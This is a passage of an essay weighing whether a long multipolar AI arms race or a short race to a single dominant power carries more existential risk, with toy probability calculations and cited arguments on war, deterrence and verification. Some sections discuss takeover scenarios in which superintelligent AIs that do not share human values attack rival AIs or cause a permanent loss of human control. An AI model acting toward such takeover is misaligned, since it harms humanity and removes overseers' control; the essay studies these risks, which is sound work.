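This argument is weaker for an AI arms race because it assumes that safeguards speed up along with dangerous technology. The 2024 version includes an example in which danger rises with technology while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. In that example, speeding up technology turns a future that humanity might survive into certain catastrophe. Treaties and inspection systems are probably more like those safety measures than like AI models, because they depend on trust between governments, which faster chips don't speed up.

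Trammell and Aschenbrenner are also less confident about step risk. If each experiment is equally dangerous however many others are under way, going faster only brings the same risks forward. But in a passage from their paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they write that faster growth adds to the danger if risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. For example, if the yearly risk is proportional to the square of the speed, making the same progress in twice the time halves the total risk, even if nobody learns anything.

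Whether a shift in power leads to war probably depends on how fast it happens. By Powell's argument, a shift that would rule out a deal to avoid war if it happened in one year might leave room for one if it took ten.

Others think the risks of waiting are small. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would cut the existential risk from AI by about 1%, while adding only 0.0001% of risk from natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. It also considers the existential risk from nuclear war and climate change too low to justify hurrying. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom similarly judged the risks of staying in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the risk of creating it. But both comparisons are based on a fairly ordinary world. If the delay consisted of more years of arms racing, the risk of war would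 probably be higher, which would make waiting more dangerous.

### The case for a slow race between several powers

Cotton-Barratt argues that rapid change makes war more likely. It worsens the problems of commitment and private information that Fearon described, and leaders may not understand what the latest systems can do. There should be ways of sharing AI's benefits, and power over AI, that every nuclear state would prefer to war, but leaders may not find them in time. Cotton-Barratt therefore thinks that a lasting slowdown would help, but that a temporary pause could backfire if progress was more explosive afterwards or if some states kept working in secret.

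A slower race would also let governments practise. American and Chinese officials could use their new incident channel for minor break-ins by AI agents and discover its faults before a serious crisis. They could also develop AI systems to inspect each other's programmes without exposing secrets, which Cotton-Barratt considers one of the more promising uses of AI for peace. But Cotton-Barratt expects the dangers to arrive before rivals can trust such tools, unless someone deliberately works to speed up their development.

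Another advantage of a long race is that no one group would control the outcome. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the faster and more concentrated progress is, the more likely it is that the first project to build AGI will decide what happens to the rest of the world. That project might share its power, but nobody else could force it to.

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a related argument about superintelligent AIs. Suppose each one has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are many, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values, and people could survive in a coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer than one.

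The benefit is much smaller with only a few AIs. With 20 independent systems, there is an 88% chance that at least one is on humanity's side, but with two, the chance is only 19%. The systems might also not be independent, because rivals who stay close by copying each other's methods could copy each other's mistakes too. All their AIs might then fail in the same way.

Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, thinks uncertainty could help keep the peace. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that neither side can be confident of winning, because neither knows what the other has built or how well its own systems would work in a war. If it became clear who would win, the losing side might take desperate measures. Drexler's example is a nuclear explosion high above the coast, which could wreck the electronics in data centres without directly killing anyone.

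In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler describes a path on which rivals keep their competitive policies for now and switch to cooperation later. By then, AI would have helped them produce secure software, ways to verify each other's weapons, and large numbers of defensive systems that are no use for attack. A long race could plausibly end this way. But Drexler expects the defensive systems to come last, so the rivals would have to survive most of the race before they could rely on them.

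### The case for getting it over with

The opposing argument is that a longer race leaves more time for things to go wrong. Military programmes would acquire budgets and defenders over the years, which might make the late switch that Drexler hopes for politically harder. Each additional year would also add to the risk that a faulty warning system or a reckless leader starts a war. The rivals would have to get through every crisis, because a single failure could undo decades of restraint.

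Even *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which favours having several powers, acknowledges that advanced AI could let many groups launch biological or cyber attacks that threaten civilisation. A long race would give the technology more time to spread to these groups. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that if superintelligences fought each other indefinitely, humanity might become a "civilian casualty". If such conflict were likely enough, a one-time gamble on a single AI could be safer.

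A war might not end the race either. Cotton-Barratt expects that a nuclear war would leave many people alive and most technological knowledge intact. The surviving powers would be more frightened and more hostile, so they might rush to build powerful AI with even less care.

Some people conclude that the world should first become unipolar, with one country or coalition strong enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous weapons. They think that if hostile powers keep improving their AI, one will probably get far enough ahead to disarm the others. If so, a long race only delays that outcome and adds years of danger. A dominant power would also have no rival to fear, so it could stop AI development for as long as safety required.

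Similar predictions have failed before. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or come under a single world government. None had happened by 2000. But nobody in those years built a reliable defence against a large nuclear missile attack, and AI could change military technology much faster than it changed then.

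The greater weakness of the unipolar argument is that one power must first become dominant. The online essay *outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* predicts that attempts at unipolarity are more likely than a multipolar outcome, but also more likely to end in an existential catastrophe, because the leader might cut corners or misuse its power. A dominant power would also be able to pause, but it might not want to. A coalition formed by agreement would avoid some of these dangers, but it would need much the same trust as an agreement to stop racing.

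### Is this a fair comparison?

Attempts to win quickly could also cause a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. If states behave this way, a country that tries to win quickly should expect attacks on its AI projects. Those attacks could escalate into a war, or slow that country down and turn a short race into a long one.

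The comparison also depends on what happens after the short race. Suppose a two-year race carries a 15% risk of disaster and ends the rivalry for good. That is safer than 20 years of racing at 1% a year, which carries an 18% risk in total. But if the short race leaves two hostile powers with superintelligence, and they face the same 1% yearly risk for another 18 years, the total is 29%. A short race is much more attractive to someone who assumes its winner will be unchallenged and benevolent.

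The disasters may not be equally bad. A war between the United States and China could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave a civilisation that could recover, whereas a permanent loss of control over AI might make recovery impossible. If losing control were ten times as bad as the war, a 33% chance of war would be as bad as a 3.3% chance of losing control. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival could therefore accept a long and violent rivalry to make a loss of control less likely, while someone who cares mainly about people alive today might not.

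A race can be long without being multipolar or intense, though people also tend to treat these traits as if they went together. A calm 20-year race with a 0.5% yearly risk of war would carry a total risk of about 10%, while an intense five-year race at 3% a year would carry 14%. The Cold War became less dangerous after 1962, even though it involved the same two superpowers and a growing number of weapons.

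More powers can mean more conflicts. Two powers form one pair of potential enemies, three form three pairs, and four form six. If every pair had an independent 0.5% yearly risk of war, the chance of at least one war over 20 years would rise from about 10% with two powers to 26% with three and 45% with four. This probably exaggerates the danger, since some powers would be allies, and an attacker might hesitate if it had to fight several of them.

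A slow takeoff does not guarantee that several powers will emerge. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the first AI wins if it can prepare an attack before the second catches up and prepares a defence. If the second AI is six months behind and needs three months to prepare its defence, it survives only if the attack takes more than nine months to prepare. The length of the takeoff makes no difference, as long as it is the same for both. A slower takeoff would help the second AI only if it also shortened the lag, made attacks slower to prepare or made defences quicker to prepare.

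A race can also speed up without becoming more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing companies. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives depends on the size of the market.

The same is true of policies towards a rival. American chip controls might lengthen the race by slowing China down, but they could also make China more hostile. A reliable way to explain an AI accident could make the rivalry less dangerous without changing how long it lasts or how many countries take part.
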